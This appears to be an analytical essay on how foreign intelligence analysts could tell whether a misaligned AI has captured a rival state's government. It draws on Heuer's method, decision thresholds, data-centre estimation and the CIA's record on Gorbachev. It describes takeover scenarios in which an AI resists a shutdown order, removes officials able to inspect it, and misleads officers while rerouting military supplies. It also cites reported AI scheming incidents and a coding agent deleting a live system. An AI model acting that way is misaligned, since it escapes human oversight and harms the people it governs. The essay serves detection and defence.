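Heuer thought analysts often settled on a favorite explanation and noticed how much evidence fitted it, without asking whether the same evidence fitted the alternatives. A fever, for example, is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness it is. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes an eight-step remedy. Analysts list every reasonable hypothesis and all the important evidence, then mark in a matrix whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. They delete evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well and try to disprove the hypotheses. Next they ask how the conclusion would change if a few key items were false. Finally, they report how likely each hypothesis is and name future events that would change their minds.

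The matrix below applies this to an invented state. C means consistent and I means inconsistent.

| Evidence | Humans govern and use AI heavily | The president seized power with obedient AI | A misaligned AI governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government's largest data center has doubled in size | C | C | C |
| The president says she makes every major decision | C | C | C |
| Generals who opposed automating the army have vanished | I | C | C |
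| The president ordered the AI shut down, and it kept running | I | I | C |

The data center and the president's statement fit all three hypotheses, so analysts would delete them. The hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies ranks highest. Here that is AI control, which has none. But if the report about the failed shutdown were false, AI control would tie with a coup by the president, so analysts should find out who supplied that report and whether the rival government knew about the source.

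Heuer also distinguished a hypothesis that lacks evidence from one that evidence has disproved. Before India's 1998 nuclear tests, American intelligence reported no indication that India would test soon. Heuer thought analysts should have asked whether they could realistically expect to see any evidence if India was hiding its preparations. The same question applies to an AI that hides its control of a state. If hidden AI control had only a 10% chance of leaving visible traces, and a state free of AI control would never show them, then finding none would be weak evidence against AI control, multiplying its odds by just 0.9.

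The matrix doesn't account for base rates, so all three explanations start out equal, even though most analysts would think heavy but ordinary use of AI is far more common than capture. In the example, two reports are enough to rank the least likely explanation first.

Experiments suggest that this is a problem in practice. Dhami (2019) tested 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had trained in Heuer's method, on an invented case. They estimated the probabilities that a detainee belonged to each of four tribes, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about the detainee. The analysts who used the method were much better at judging which facts were informative, but their estimates were no more accurate than the others', and they were less likely to use the information about tribe sizes. Their probabilities for the four tribes, which should have totaled 100%, added up to 177% on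 average, compared with 154% in the other group, although chance could explain that difference. Rescaling each analyst's probabilities to total 100% helped more than the method did, cutting the average error by 35%, and averaging the rescaled answers of all 50 analysts cut it by 61%.

Tests outside intelligence agencies have been no more encouraging. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students either instruction in the method or general information about biases. Both groups chose more questions that could clear a suspect than incriminate one, so there was little bias for the method to correct. Product on Purpose's research summary, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)*, describes a 2025 experiment in which 222 law students judged an ambiguous homicide. Using the method made them more confident in their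 verdicts but no more accurate. The summary also describes an experiment with 161 participants in which Heuer's layout, which puts the hypotheses in columns, did not reduce bias, but putting them in rows did.

Intelligence agencies adopted the method without waiting for such tests. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* found that American agencies strongly promoted such techniques but had made little effort to test whether they worked. When analysts suspect that an AI has captured a state, the evidence supports using a matrix to list the alternative explanations and pick out the informative signs, then Bayes' rule to calculate the probabilities.

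### Why warnings fail anyway

Good analysis may not lead to a good decision. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence is ambiguous, judgments are mixed, and the reforms that follow each failure gradually decay. He thought major failures came mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often dismissed correct estimates, rather than from analysts who missed the relevant facts.

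Betts also thought the usual remedies created new problems. A government that always assumed the worst would respond to many threats that did not exist. A government could instead appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority, but colleagues may learn to ignore someone whose job is to disagree. A correct warning can also appear wrong if it leads the attacker to call off the attack. An AI would discredit foreign analysts in the same way if it postponed a visible move because they had noticed its preparations.

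His argument implies that no list of indicators will remove the need to act while the evidence is still uncertain. Some methods can still be better than others, because a government can reduce the number of failures even if it can't prevent them all.

### When a probability justifies action

Betts repeats an old joke about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year colleagues predicted war, and he disagreed every time. He was wrong only twice, which is an excellent record if every year counts the same, but those were the years the world wars began. How probable a threat must be before a government acts therefore depends on how much harm would come from acting on a false alarm and from ignoring a real threat.

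Let p be the probability that an AI controls the rival state. Let C be the net cost of acting if it does not, and L the net loss that acting would avoid if it does. Acting has an expected benefit of pL and an expected cost of (1 − p)C, so a government should act when pL is greater than (1 − p)C. This is the same as

p > C / (C + L).

Different measures have different thresholds. The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units.

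| Measure | C | L | Act if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign more analysts | 1 | 199 | 0.5% |
| Stop selling the state advanced chips | 40 | 360 | 10% |
| Attack its data centers, at the risk of nuclear war | 1,500 | 500 | 75% |

With these numbers, a single sign that raised the probability of AI control to 1% would justify assigning more analysts. Three signs that were almost as likely after an AI-enabled coup as under AI control would leave the probability at 8%, not quite enough to justify stopping chip sales. Three independent signs would raise it to 50%, which would justify stopping the sales but not an attack.

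A catastrophic L lowers the threshold. If stopping chip sales could prevent a disaster that raised L from 360 to 3,960, the threshold would fall from 10% to 1%. Someone who believes that a captured state could go on to kill everyone may therefore think that even a slight suspicion justifies drastic action. But attacking a nuclear power on a false suspicion could start a nuclear war for nothing. That risk belongs in C, and it raises the threshold again. Without it, the attack in the table might have a C of only 100 and a threshold of 17% instead of 75%.

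The risk of nuclear war also reduces L, because an attack could start one even if an AI did control the state. The chance that the attack fails reduces L further. If attacking would do more harm than the AI would, L is negative, and an attack is unjustified however likely AI control is.

This is why analysts need to give numbers. Heuer imagined an American ambassador in Cairo who reads that there is "little chance" of an attack on the embassy. The ambassador may do very little if he takes this to mean 1 in 100, but a lot if he takes it to mean 1 in 4. A report that there was "little chance" of AI control could lead one government to do nothing and another to stop its chip sales.

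The rule compares acting now with not acting at all, but a government can also wait for more evidence. Waiting makes sense if another sign could change the decision and the delay would do little harm. *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (SKMurphy, 2018) reproduces Schelling's observation that people cannot rise to an occasion until they are sure it is one, "which is usually too late." Delay is harmful if the AI is using the time to make itself harder to stop, because L then shrinks. If a year's wait reduced the L of stopping chip sales from 360 to 40, the threshold would rise from 10% to 50%, and the government would need much stronger evidence to justify the same measure.

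## Signs that might separate AI control from ordinary politics

An analyst who notices something odd about a rival government has at least four explanations to compare. A misaligned AI may have captured the state. A human ruler may govern through obedient AI systems, perhaps after an AI-enabled coup. The country may have gone through an ordinary change of leader or policy. Or its officials may still make the decisions but use AI heavily. Nobody has observed a state captured by AI, so analysts have to estimate the likelihood ratio of each sign by reasoning about how each kind of government would behave.

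### Leaders

Leaders in closed regimes often read prepared statements aloud, so a president who sticks to a text reveals little. Observers learn more from what happens after she departs from it. Suppose a visiting foreign minister, walking with her in a garden without aides or phones, asks her to free a jailed fisherman, and she agrees. If she rules through obedient AI, the fisherman may be home within days, because nobody can obstruct her. In an ordinary government, the interior ministry might object for weeks, and senior colleagues might overrule a new and weak president.

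If a foreign government asked for the release of a detained fisherman, a state under AI control would probably agree, as an ordinary state would, because a patient AI would comply on minor matters. A request for foreign engineers to visit a data center would be a better test. If the state's leader promised the visit and later withdrew the offer with a vague excuse, that would be consistent with AI control, but also with a defense ministry worried about spies.

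A leader who stops meeting foreigners alone is a weaker sign. Illness, fear of assassination or a nervous security service could explain it, and an AI that had already shaped the leader's opinions would not need to prevent such meetings.

Diplomats can also compare what a leader says in private and in public. The two usually differ because politicians have to please their supporters. A president who privately apologized for a policy and said he could not change it might be controlled by an AI or by his generals. If his private and public statements matched completely, he might sincerely share every conclusion an AI had led him to. An obedient AI might equally have made him so powerful that he no longer had to please anyone.

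### Officials

New leaders commonly dismiss their predecessors' allies, so a purge alone is weak evidence of anything unusual. Analysts would learn more from who was removed. A ruler with obedient AI would want to remove people who could refuse orders or lead a revolt, such as popular generals, and keep relatives and loyal friends. An AI that had captured the state would have more reason to remove people who could inspect it, replace it or cut off its power, even if they were devoted to the ruler.

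This difference is narrow. A ruler might also dismiss the engineers because he feared they could secretly make the AI loyal to themselves, but he would then need replacements he trusted. Posts that stayed empty, or went to people who could not do the work, would point more to capture than to a suspicious ruler.

Foreign diplomats might also find that their contacts in a ministry no longer know what their own government is about to do, but this also happens whenever a leader concentrates power in a private office. In a government that only used AI heavily, the ministry might have far fewer clerks, but its minister could still explain and change its position.

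A defector's general claim that an AI runs the government is weak evidence, because officials see only their own part of a government and asylum seekers have a reason to tell their hosts something dramatic. Analysts can more easily check an account of a particular order that includes its date, who gave it and what happened next. The evidence would be much stronger if two officials from different agencies, who had never met, described the same failed order, though the AI could have misled both.

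### Decisions

In governments run by people, officials quarrel, and their quarrels affect what the government does. The political scientist Graham Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared three ways of explaining a government's actions. The first treats the government as a single person who chooses the best means to an end. The second treats its actions as the output of large organizations that follow routines. The third, bureaucratic politics, explains its actions as the results of bargaining among officials who want different things because they hold different jobs.

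His examples came from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American officials decided on October 4 to send a U-2 over western Cuba, but the plane did not fly until ten days later, when it found the Soviet missiles. In the meantime, the State Department argued for something less risky, such as drones, and the Air Force and the CIA argued over whose pilots should fly. When President Kennedy's advisers considered a small air strike on the missiles, the Air Force planned a much larger one that also covered airports and storage depots. It justified the larger strike by calling the missiles mobile, but civilian experts later found that moving and reassembling them would take six days.

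A captured state might show fewer of these delays and compromises. Its ministries might announce the same policy in the same words on the same day, with no leaked complaints. Its budget might also shift abruptly. Allison observed that organizations base each year's budget on the last, so each agency's share changes slowly. If an army lost a third of its money to data centers in one year and no general objected, the way the state made decisions would have changed.

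A government that stops bargaining with its soldiers and civil servants has not necessarily fallen under AI control, since a human ruler whose AI had replaced them would not have to bargain with them either. A new leader may also push through many decisions quickly before agencies learn to resist. Heavy use of AI can make a government faster and more consistent even when people remain in control, because ministries that use the same model will write alike and may approve its proposals quickly. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect uncontrolled AI, cites documented military cases in which officers approved an AI system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds.

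A partial capture could even make quarrels within the government worse. If an AI controlled the finance ministry but not the army, the ministry and the army might fight over every budget, and to foreign analysts this would look like a human government with more infighting than usual.

Allison warned that accurate accounts of bargaining are rare, because documents tend to obscure it and each participant knows only a small part of the story. Foreigners who could never observe a closed regime's internal arguments would have trouble noticing if those arguments stopped. Later critics also argued that Allison's models needed substantial reformulation.

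A disobeyed order suggests AI control only if no human organization had a motive for disobeying it, because human organizations also ignore their leaders. In Allison's account of the naval blockade of Cuba, several participants recalled that Kennedy had told the navy to move the blockade closer to the island, to give the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev more time to decide. Allison calculated from the time and place of the first boarding that the American destroyer was probably still on the navy's original line despite Kennedy's order.

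### Resources and security

An AI with almost any goal would value electricity, chips and machines that can work without people. A captured state might therefore favor data centers and automated factories more than any human faction wanted. During a winter electricity shortage, for example, it might cut power to apartment blocks and to a steelworks owned by the president's brother while keeping a new data center running. A human-led government that used AI heavily might also protect the data center if hospitals relied on it, but the brother would complain and probably get compensation.

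This sign is much less useful in an arms race. Generals who believe that AI will decide the next war want more data centers, and so do companies that sell AI services. A ruler who fears strikes and mutinies wants automated factories. Analysts would have to find projects that hurt the whole ruling circle, since a project that hurts only some members may just mean that the others won a policy dispute.

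Governments normally protect their leaders and capital cities first. Satellites can photograph air-defense batteries, fences and guard posts, so analysts could see whether a state that expected war was moving its defenses from the capital to a data center and the power plant beside it. A human ruler who depended on obedient AI would guard the data center too, but would be very unlikely to leave himself undefended. However, ordinary governments also defend data centers that run military software, and one that thought its leader was safe in a bunker might move its air defenses elsewhere.

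Who may enter the building that houses the AI could be more revealing than how many soldiers surround it. A ruler with obedient AI would want his own guards to be able to reach the main power switch, while an AI in control would want to keep everyone away from it, including those guards. Who has access is hard to see from space, and an AI with copies in many ordinary buildings might not guard any of them conspicuously.

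### Estimating a rival's computing power

Outsiders can already make good estimates of the size of large data centers. The research organization Epoch AI keeps a public database of them, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how it works. Researchers look for news reports, building permits and satellite images. In the images, they search for a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation, which distinguishes a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. They then estimate the electricity its computers use:

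IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, such as lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Where researchers had another estimate, the model's results fell between 77% and 118% of it. Mistaking the type of equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, applied the wrong formula, and got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts.

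To estimate computing capacity from power use, analysts also need to know which chips a site uses. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the method to a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia. It estimates that the computers use 170 megawatts and have the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. That is about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with roughly 1 kilowatt for an actual H100, because Epoch AI thinks the site uses less efficient Huawei chips. The same electricity would run about 170,000 H100s, so an analyst who guessed the wrong chips could be wrong by a factor of two. In August 2026, Epoch AI judged that one of the site's buildings was operating, partly because colored streaks in the image showed that some cooling fans were turning.

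Small sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. This threshold rests on a single analysis, in which an image classifier found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

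Electricity records could help locate data centers, which use power steadily day and night. But smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too, and a rival's utilities would have to hand over the records. Infrared satellites don't require the rival's cooperation, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes them as a promising way to find concealed sites by their heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that geophysical sensors already in use could look for underground construction, but that satellites probably can't distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. Underwater sites would be hard to find by any of these methods, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

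Analysts can also track AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that uses customs and production data to estimate which countries have them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. They expect that much of the rest could be traced too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They would not rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state were actively hiding a site. The record is also incomplete in peacetime. Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

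Such estimates show how much AI a state could run, but not who is giving the orders. Epoch AI often does not know which company uses the computers even in American data centers. An AI also would not need a visible site to keep running. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that a leading model needs at least eight to sixteen of these chips, and some designs need 72 or more. A copy of a system that directed a government could therefore fit in the shipping container. Serving thousands of officials at once would take many more chips, so a large data center still matters, but destroying it might not remove the AI.

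### Digital traces

Bollinger and colleagues looked for traces that an uncontrolled AI might leave in public or partly public data. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 14 anonymous practitioners from fields including cybersecurity, open-source investigation, human rights and AI safety. They worked for twelve weeks through the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact and published their study in June 2026.

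They described two threat models. In one, a power-seeking agent escapes its developer and gathers computers, money and other resources. In the other, which they called institutional compromise, an institution deliberately gives an AI access to its systems. Their example is a defense ministry that lets an AI manage military supplies. The AI starts rerouting them according to its own assessment of threats, and its explanations satisfy the officers who ask. Over six months, the ministry comes to depend on the AI so much that overruling it would disrupt operations. The ministry discovers the damage only in combat, when forward units run short.

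Institutional compromise is close to a captured state, but the AI in the example is only trying too hard to do its assigned job and has not taken over decisions about war, budgets and command. Bollinger and colleagues think institutional compromise requires no ability that AI systems lack. They cite a December 2025 incident in which an Amazon coding agent, assigned a routine fix, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

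Outsiders would have trouble detecting institutional compromise because the AI is authorized to do almost everything it does. Bollinger and colleagues suggest watching for contracts going to fewer suppliers, budgets that depart from the stated strategy, and contract changes that gradually widen the system's role. Public statements might also shift from "AI-assisted" to "AI-driven". A closed regime could withhold or rewrite most of these records, and an ordinary government adopting AI would produce many of the same changes.

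Some interviewees considered how an uncontrolled AI's behavior might differ from a person's. They distrusted working hours as a sign, since an AI that can work all night can also imitate office hours. They had more confidence in two other signs. The AI might do far more than a task required, for example by disguising an entire program where a human attacker would rename a few variables. It might also use the skill of a state's best hackers on a trivial target. If the suspect is a state, only the choice of target would stand out in that second case, because the state's human hackers may already be that good.

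The table lists the study's 12 traces and ratings. The last column is an inference about a system running in a rival state's own data centers and is not part of the study.

| Trace | Feasibility | Detection value | In a rival state's own data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' transcripts of disobedient or manipulative AI | High | High | Mostly lost, apart from leaks |
| Excessive thoroughness, or great skill used for a small goal | High | High | Survives in operations abroad |
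| Network traffic to companies that run leading models | Medium | High | Lost |
| Plausible explanations that hide what the AI is doing | Medium | High | Lost without an inside source |
| Unexpected outside connections or copying | Low; high with regulatory access | High | Survives if the AI reaches foreign networks |
| Procurement, budget and regulatory records | High | Medium | Survives in foreign suppliers' records |
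| Public code, leaked keys and unapproved AI tools | High | Medium | Mostly lost |
| Reports to AI incident databases | High | Medium | Mostly lost |
| Software suppliers' security records | Medium | Medium | Survives only for foreign software |
| Recognizable habits in how agents set up servers | Medium | Medium | Survives on servers abroad |
| Decisions or attacks carried out in nonhuman ways | Medium | Medium | Survives in operations abroad |
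| Continuous activity at inhuman speed | Medium | Low | Survives, but shows only automation |

One interviewee called monitoring traffic to model providers the most reliable strategy. It works because an agent that relies on a company's model must send that company a request for each step of its reasoning. A state that ran its own model wouldn't send these requests, and Bollinger and colleagues accept that outsiders can see almost nothing of an agent that runs entirely on its operator's own hardware. The traces most likely to remain come from what the state does or buys abroad, but a ruler with obedient AI could leave the same traces.

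The highly rated trace from users' transcripts has the most data behind it. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collects conversations with AI systems that people have posted online. It searches them for scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues a goal its users did not intend. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, identified from more than 183,000 transcripts. The last month had 4.9 times as many incidents as the first. One AI kept up a deception for months, and another deceived a different AI to get around a restriction.

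Reported incidents have continued to rise. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) puts the Observatory's count for July at more than 300, nearly twice June's. By August the total for 2026 had passed 1,600, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). These counts show that systems in ordinary use sometimes deceive people, which makes capture easier to imagine. But they depend on users noticing the behavior and choosing to post about it, and officials in a closed regime are unlikely to post their ministry's transcripts.

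Bollinger and colleagues call their frameworks exploratory. They had not validated any of the frameworks on a confirmed case of loss of control because they knew of none. Only three experts assessed the behavioral signs, and only four assessed the infrastructure. One interviewee said that years of attempts to flag abnormal computer activity automatically had never really succeeded. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) later placed three incidents from the summer of 2026, involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, at Level 2 on its 0-to-5 scale. Those incidents could help researchers test some of the traces, but none involved control of a government.

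The study also leaves out two problems that matter a great deal here. It excludes people who deliberately use AI to cause harm, so it does not cover how to distinguish a state captured by AI from one whose ruler has obedient AI. It also does not address which country a data center is in or what an analyst in another country could legally see.

Some of its concepts also fit a captured state badly. It matches its traces to seven warning signs from the Institute for Security and Technology, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorized acquisition of resources. An AI that directed a state could have a minister authorize any acquisition, so none would need to be unauthorized.

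### Comparing the explanations

The table below summarizes what analysts might expect to see under each explanation. Its entries are reasoning, not observations.

| Signs | Captured state | Human ruler with obedient AI | Ordinary change of leader or policy | Ordinary government that uses AI heavily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Unscripted promises fail when they threaten the AI | The ruler departs from the brief, and promises take effect | A weak new leader keeps to the brief; rivals may block promises | Leaders use AI briefs but can reject them |
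| Officials | People able to inspect or stop the AI lose their posts, even if loyal to the ruler | Rivals and people able to refuse orders go; trusted relatives stay | The old leader's allies go, and new people replace them | Clerical staff shrink; ministers keep their authority |
| Decisions | Fast and consistent, with little bargaining | Fast, with little bargaining, but subject to the ruler's changes of mind | A burst of new policies, then bargaining resumes | Paperwork is fast and uniform; agencies still fight over money |
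| Resources | Power, chips and robots gain even when the whole ruling circle loses | Power, chips and robots gain, and so do the ruler's family and guards | Money moves to the new leader's supporters and projects | Data centers grow where companies, agencies or voters benefit |
| Security | Data centers come before leaders and cities; few people may enter | Data centers and the ruler both get strong protection; his guards control access | Leaders, cities and command posts come first | Important data centers get ordinary commercial or military protection |
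| Digital traces | Few at home; some in operations and purchases abroad | Few at home; some in operations and purchases abroad | Little change | Leaks, user complaints and incident reports, if people can publish them |

Signs involving officials, resources and security could all show that a state's power now depended on machines instead of people. AI control, or a human ruler with obedient AI, would then be a more likely explanation than ordinary politics. Foreign governments usually couldn't tell from these signs which of the two it was, because a dictator and an AI would both have reason to disarm the army and protect the data centers.

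The other signs are more ambiguous. Fast and consistent decisions could easily come from an ordinary government that uses AI heavily. Digital traces barely distinguish a captured state from one whose leader has obedient AI. The leader's behavior can help tell them apart, since a leader whose AI obeys should be able to keep a surprising promise. But a captured leader may look just like an ordinary one who is weak, ill or afraid of the generals.

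### When the ruler and the AI want different things

Dahl's test requires decisions on which the AI and its ruler would disagree, and decisions about safeguards are a good place to start. Dictators often have rival security services watch each other so that none can overthrow them. A careful ruler who depended on AI might likewise keep a competing system from another developer and have a trusted relative guard the power switch. If a ruler who distrusted everyone else gave up both safeguards, it would be more likely that the AI had captured him. He might have had a human reason, though, such as advice that a second system would be easier for foreigners to hack.

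Most rulers want to stay safe, and many want to enrich their families or choose their successors. If a state repeatedly sacrificed all of these interests to build data centers, an AI pursuing its own goal would be a better explanation than an AI obeying the ruler. A single sacrifice would be much weaker evidence, because a ruler might accept it to win a war.

Foreign governments might also learn from the deals a ruler rejects. Suppose they offer to lift sanctions and guarantee his safety if he lets inspectors examine the AI. He could refuse because he fears spies. But that explanation would be less convincing if he had already accepted humiliating inspections of his missile sites and nuclear plants, and refused only the one that threatened the AI.

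A state under AI control might start projects that serve neither its ruler nor any faction. One expert told Bollinger and colleagues that the first uncontrolled systems might behave strangely, repeating patterns from their training, rather than act as skilled strategists. Human rulers also pursue odd projects, so analysts would want to know whether the ruler had ever shown an interest in the one in question.

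A ruler's death could be especially informative. Suppose his daughter succeeds him after promising for years to shut down the largest data center. A lasting shutdown would suggest that she governs. If she drops the plan within a week, an AI may have stopped her, or the generals may have persuaded her that the army couldn't fight without the data center. If she then tried to buy a replacement system that the generals liked, and the order never reached the supplier, that would be some evidence of AI control, because the generals would have had little reason to block it.

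## What Western intelligence saw and missed in the late Soviet Union

Between 1985 and 1991 the Soviet Union changed faster than almost any other closed regime that outsiders have studied. The United States has since declassified much of its analysts' work from those years, so historians can compare their forecasts with what happened. The analysts had to judge whether a surprising change of policy was what it seemed, and whether the people in office were losing control. Analysts studying a state that might be under AI control would face the same two questions.

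Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Communist Party in March 1985, after three elderly leaders had died in less than two and a half years. The two main kinds of analysis American officials read about him were papers from the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis and National Intelligence Estimates, which gave the joint view of all the American intelligence agencies. The two sometimes differed sharply.

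### Reform or trick?

Foreigners got some of their first good evidence about Gorbachev by talking to him. He visited Britain in December 1984 and argued freely with Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, who told the BBC, "We can do business together." The National Security Archive's *Gorbachev File* (2016), a collection of declassified documents, contrasts him with infirm predecessors who slowly read from notes others had prepared. By June 1985 the CIA was calling him "the new broom".

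These meetings showed that Gorbachev could think for himself, but not what he would do with power. He might modernize the Soviet Union only to make it a stronger opponent. For this reason, Brent Scowcroft, who became President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser in 1989, considered him potentially more dangerous than his predecessors. In *US Intelligence on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, 1989-1991*, the CIA historian Benjamin Fischer recounts that Scowcroft remembered how a thaw in the 1970s had ended in disappointment. He worried that the United States would disarm while Soviet forces stayed intact.

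One early argument that the reforms were real was based on the cost of Soviet nuclear forces. In 1986 the agencies forecast which nuclear forces the Soviet Union would deploy over the next decade. The Office of Soviet Analysis calculated that even the smallest of these forces would require spending on strategic weapons to grow by 11% a year, or more than two-thirds over five years. Soviet spending on these weapons had grown nearly that fast for five years only once, from 1966 to 1970, when the economy was growing more than twice as fast as analysts expected for the late 1980s. Gorbachev's main promise was to modernize civilian industry. He could not do that and also pay for the buildup without large cuts in conventional forces, so either the forecast was wrong or he did not intend to keep his promise.

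The office tried to add this argument to the estimate as a dissent, but the estimate appeared without it. Douglas MacEachin, who headed the office from 1984 to March 1989, writes in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* that some officials thought Gorbachev's plan was a gambit to gain "breathing space".

In September 1986 the agencies jointly judged that nothing would force Gorbachev to compromise substantially on arms control in the next two years or so. If President Reagan kept his missile defense plan, they expected Gorbachev to become more stubborn and wait for the next president. Garthoff wrote in *Analyzing Soviet Politics and Foreign Policy*, a history published by the CIA, that these judgments "could not have been more wrong". In 1987 Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy a whole class of missiles and accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had flatly refused.

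### The troop cut of December 1988

MacEachin's office came close to forecasting Gorbachev's next surprise. In June 1988 it saw "a good chance" that he would make unilateral defense cuts by the end of the decade. In their joint estimate that November, the agencies instead thought he would prefer mutual cuts, which would preserve the Soviet bloc's advantage in numbers, and that an acceptable agreement could take years.

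On December 7, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 within two years, whatever the West did. This was about a tenth of the 5.2 million people under arms. He also promised to withdraw 50,000 troops from Eastern Europe.

Soon afterwards MacEachin told Congress that the CIA had never really studied the Soviet Union as a country where pressure for political transformation might be building. He said that he would not have published such a study even if it had existed, because people would have called for his dismissal. If his analysts had predicted the troop cut a week before the speech, he said, "we would have been told we were crazy."

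MacEachin's testimony describes a different problem from the lack of imagination that Thomas Schelling saw before Pearl Harbor. MacEachin's analysts had imagined a unilateral troop cut, though not its size or date. But analysts who expect ridicule may leave their least conventional conclusions out of their reports, so readers never learn that anyone considered them. A paper suggesting that an AI controlled a rival government would probably sound even stranger than one predicting the troop cut.

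The argument about Gorbachev's motives continued after the announcement. Later that month the agencies reported that they could see no basic change in Soviet spending, purchases or training for nuclear forces. This was weak evidence against reform, because a new policy takes years to affect weapons programs, and the agencies would have seen much the same thing whether or not Gorbachev was sincere.

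In April 1989 the agencies gave their disagreements a section in the main text of an estimate instead of the usual footnote. Some analysts thought Gorbachev's changes were largely tactical. They pointed to earlier failed reforms and short-lived thaws, and saw a serious risk that Moscow would become combative again once its economy recovered. Others thought he had changed his view of what the Soviet Union needed. They cited the withdrawal from Afghanistan, completed in February, and his growing tolerance of power sharing in Eastern Europe.

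Both explanations fit what Gorbachev had done so far. They implied different behavior once the Soviet Union was stronger, which nobody could observe yet. President Bush decided to wait for more evidence. In a speech that May, he said that "promises are never enough."

Steps that were hard to reverse proved more informative than speeches. In May 1988 the agencies judged that Moscow would use force if necessary to keep control of Eastern Europe, but when communist governments fell there in 1989, Gorbachev did not send troops. Soviet military power was also shrinking. In 1985 analysts estimated that the Soviet bloc had enough supplies in Central Europe to fight NATO for 60 to 90 days, but by 1989 they had lowered that estimate to 30 to 45 days. In April 1990 they concluded that the planned withdrawals would virtually eliminate the bloc's ability to attack without reinforcements.

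By then Gorbachev's sincerity mattered less, because a successor who wanted to return to confrontation would have lacked the means. The Bush administration tried to secure as many agreements as it could that would outlast him. Governments that suspected an AI controlled a rival state could likewise seek real cuts in that state's armed forces, which would make it less dangerous whether a person or an AI had ordered them.

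### Three kinds of warning

Analysts also had to judge whether Gorbachev and the Soviet system would survive. Bruce Berkowitz (2008), in *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse*, divides this task into three kinds of warning. For long-range warning, analysts look five to ten years ahead and identify slow trends, such as a failing economy, so that a government has time to change its strategy. For intermediate warning, they look one to five years ahead and compare the ways a crisis could develop, so that a president can adjust policy within a term.

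Immediate warning covers a year or less. Berkowitz says it requires analysts to name "gates", which are specific developments that must occur before the final crisis can begin, and then determine whether they have occurred. A gate is stricter than an ordinary indicator because, if analysts have chosen it correctly, the crisis cannot begin without it.

The CIA gave good long-range warning of Soviet economic trouble. In July 1977 it reported that the Soviet Union could no longer grow quickly just by adding more workers and capital, and that its leaders would face hard choices. The Reagan administration used this weakness in its strategy, and a May 1982 directive set the goal of making the Soviet Union bear the full consequences of its economic failings.

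The agencies were less successful at predicting the political consequences. In November 1985 they described the country's many problems but judged that these would not challenge the Kremlin's political control in the next five years or for the foreseeable future. The Communist Party gave up its legal monopoly on power in March 1990, well within the five years, and in November 1990 the agencies themselves wrote that the old communist order was in its "death throes". In *The CIA Vindicated*, Berkowitz and Richelson defend the forecast by noting that its five years ended just before the collapse of 1991, but these earlier events make that defense too generous.

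MacEachin has a better defense, which is that the outcome depended on decisions nobody had made yet. Shortly before Gorbachev took power, the American embassy in Moscow speculated that the city's party chief, Viktor Grishin, had become the leading contender. MacEachin asks whether the Soviet Union would still have broken up in 1991 if Grishin had won.

Intermediate warning improved in 1989. In April the CIA wrote that the Soviet Union was less stable than at any time since Stalin's purges in the 1930s, and that the elite's anger could lead to a coup or to Gorbachev's legal removal or assassination. Berkowitz calls this paper a National Intelligence Estimate but cites it in a footnote as a CIA paper. The distinction matters because the agencies as a group were more optimistic. In their joint estimate that November, they thought Gorbachev would probably manage the turmoil for the next two years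 without repression severe enough to derail his reforms. The CIA dissented and saw a significant chance that he would gradually lose control.

According to Berkowitz and Richelson, the CIA was the most skeptical agency about Gorbachev's ability to keep control, and its Office of Soviet Analysis was the most skeptical part of the CIA. A government that read only the agencies' joint conclusion would have missed how worried the specialists were. The White House did notice, and in September 1989 Robert Gates, the deputy national security adviser, asked his colleague Condoleezza Rice to begin secretly planning for a Soviet collapse.

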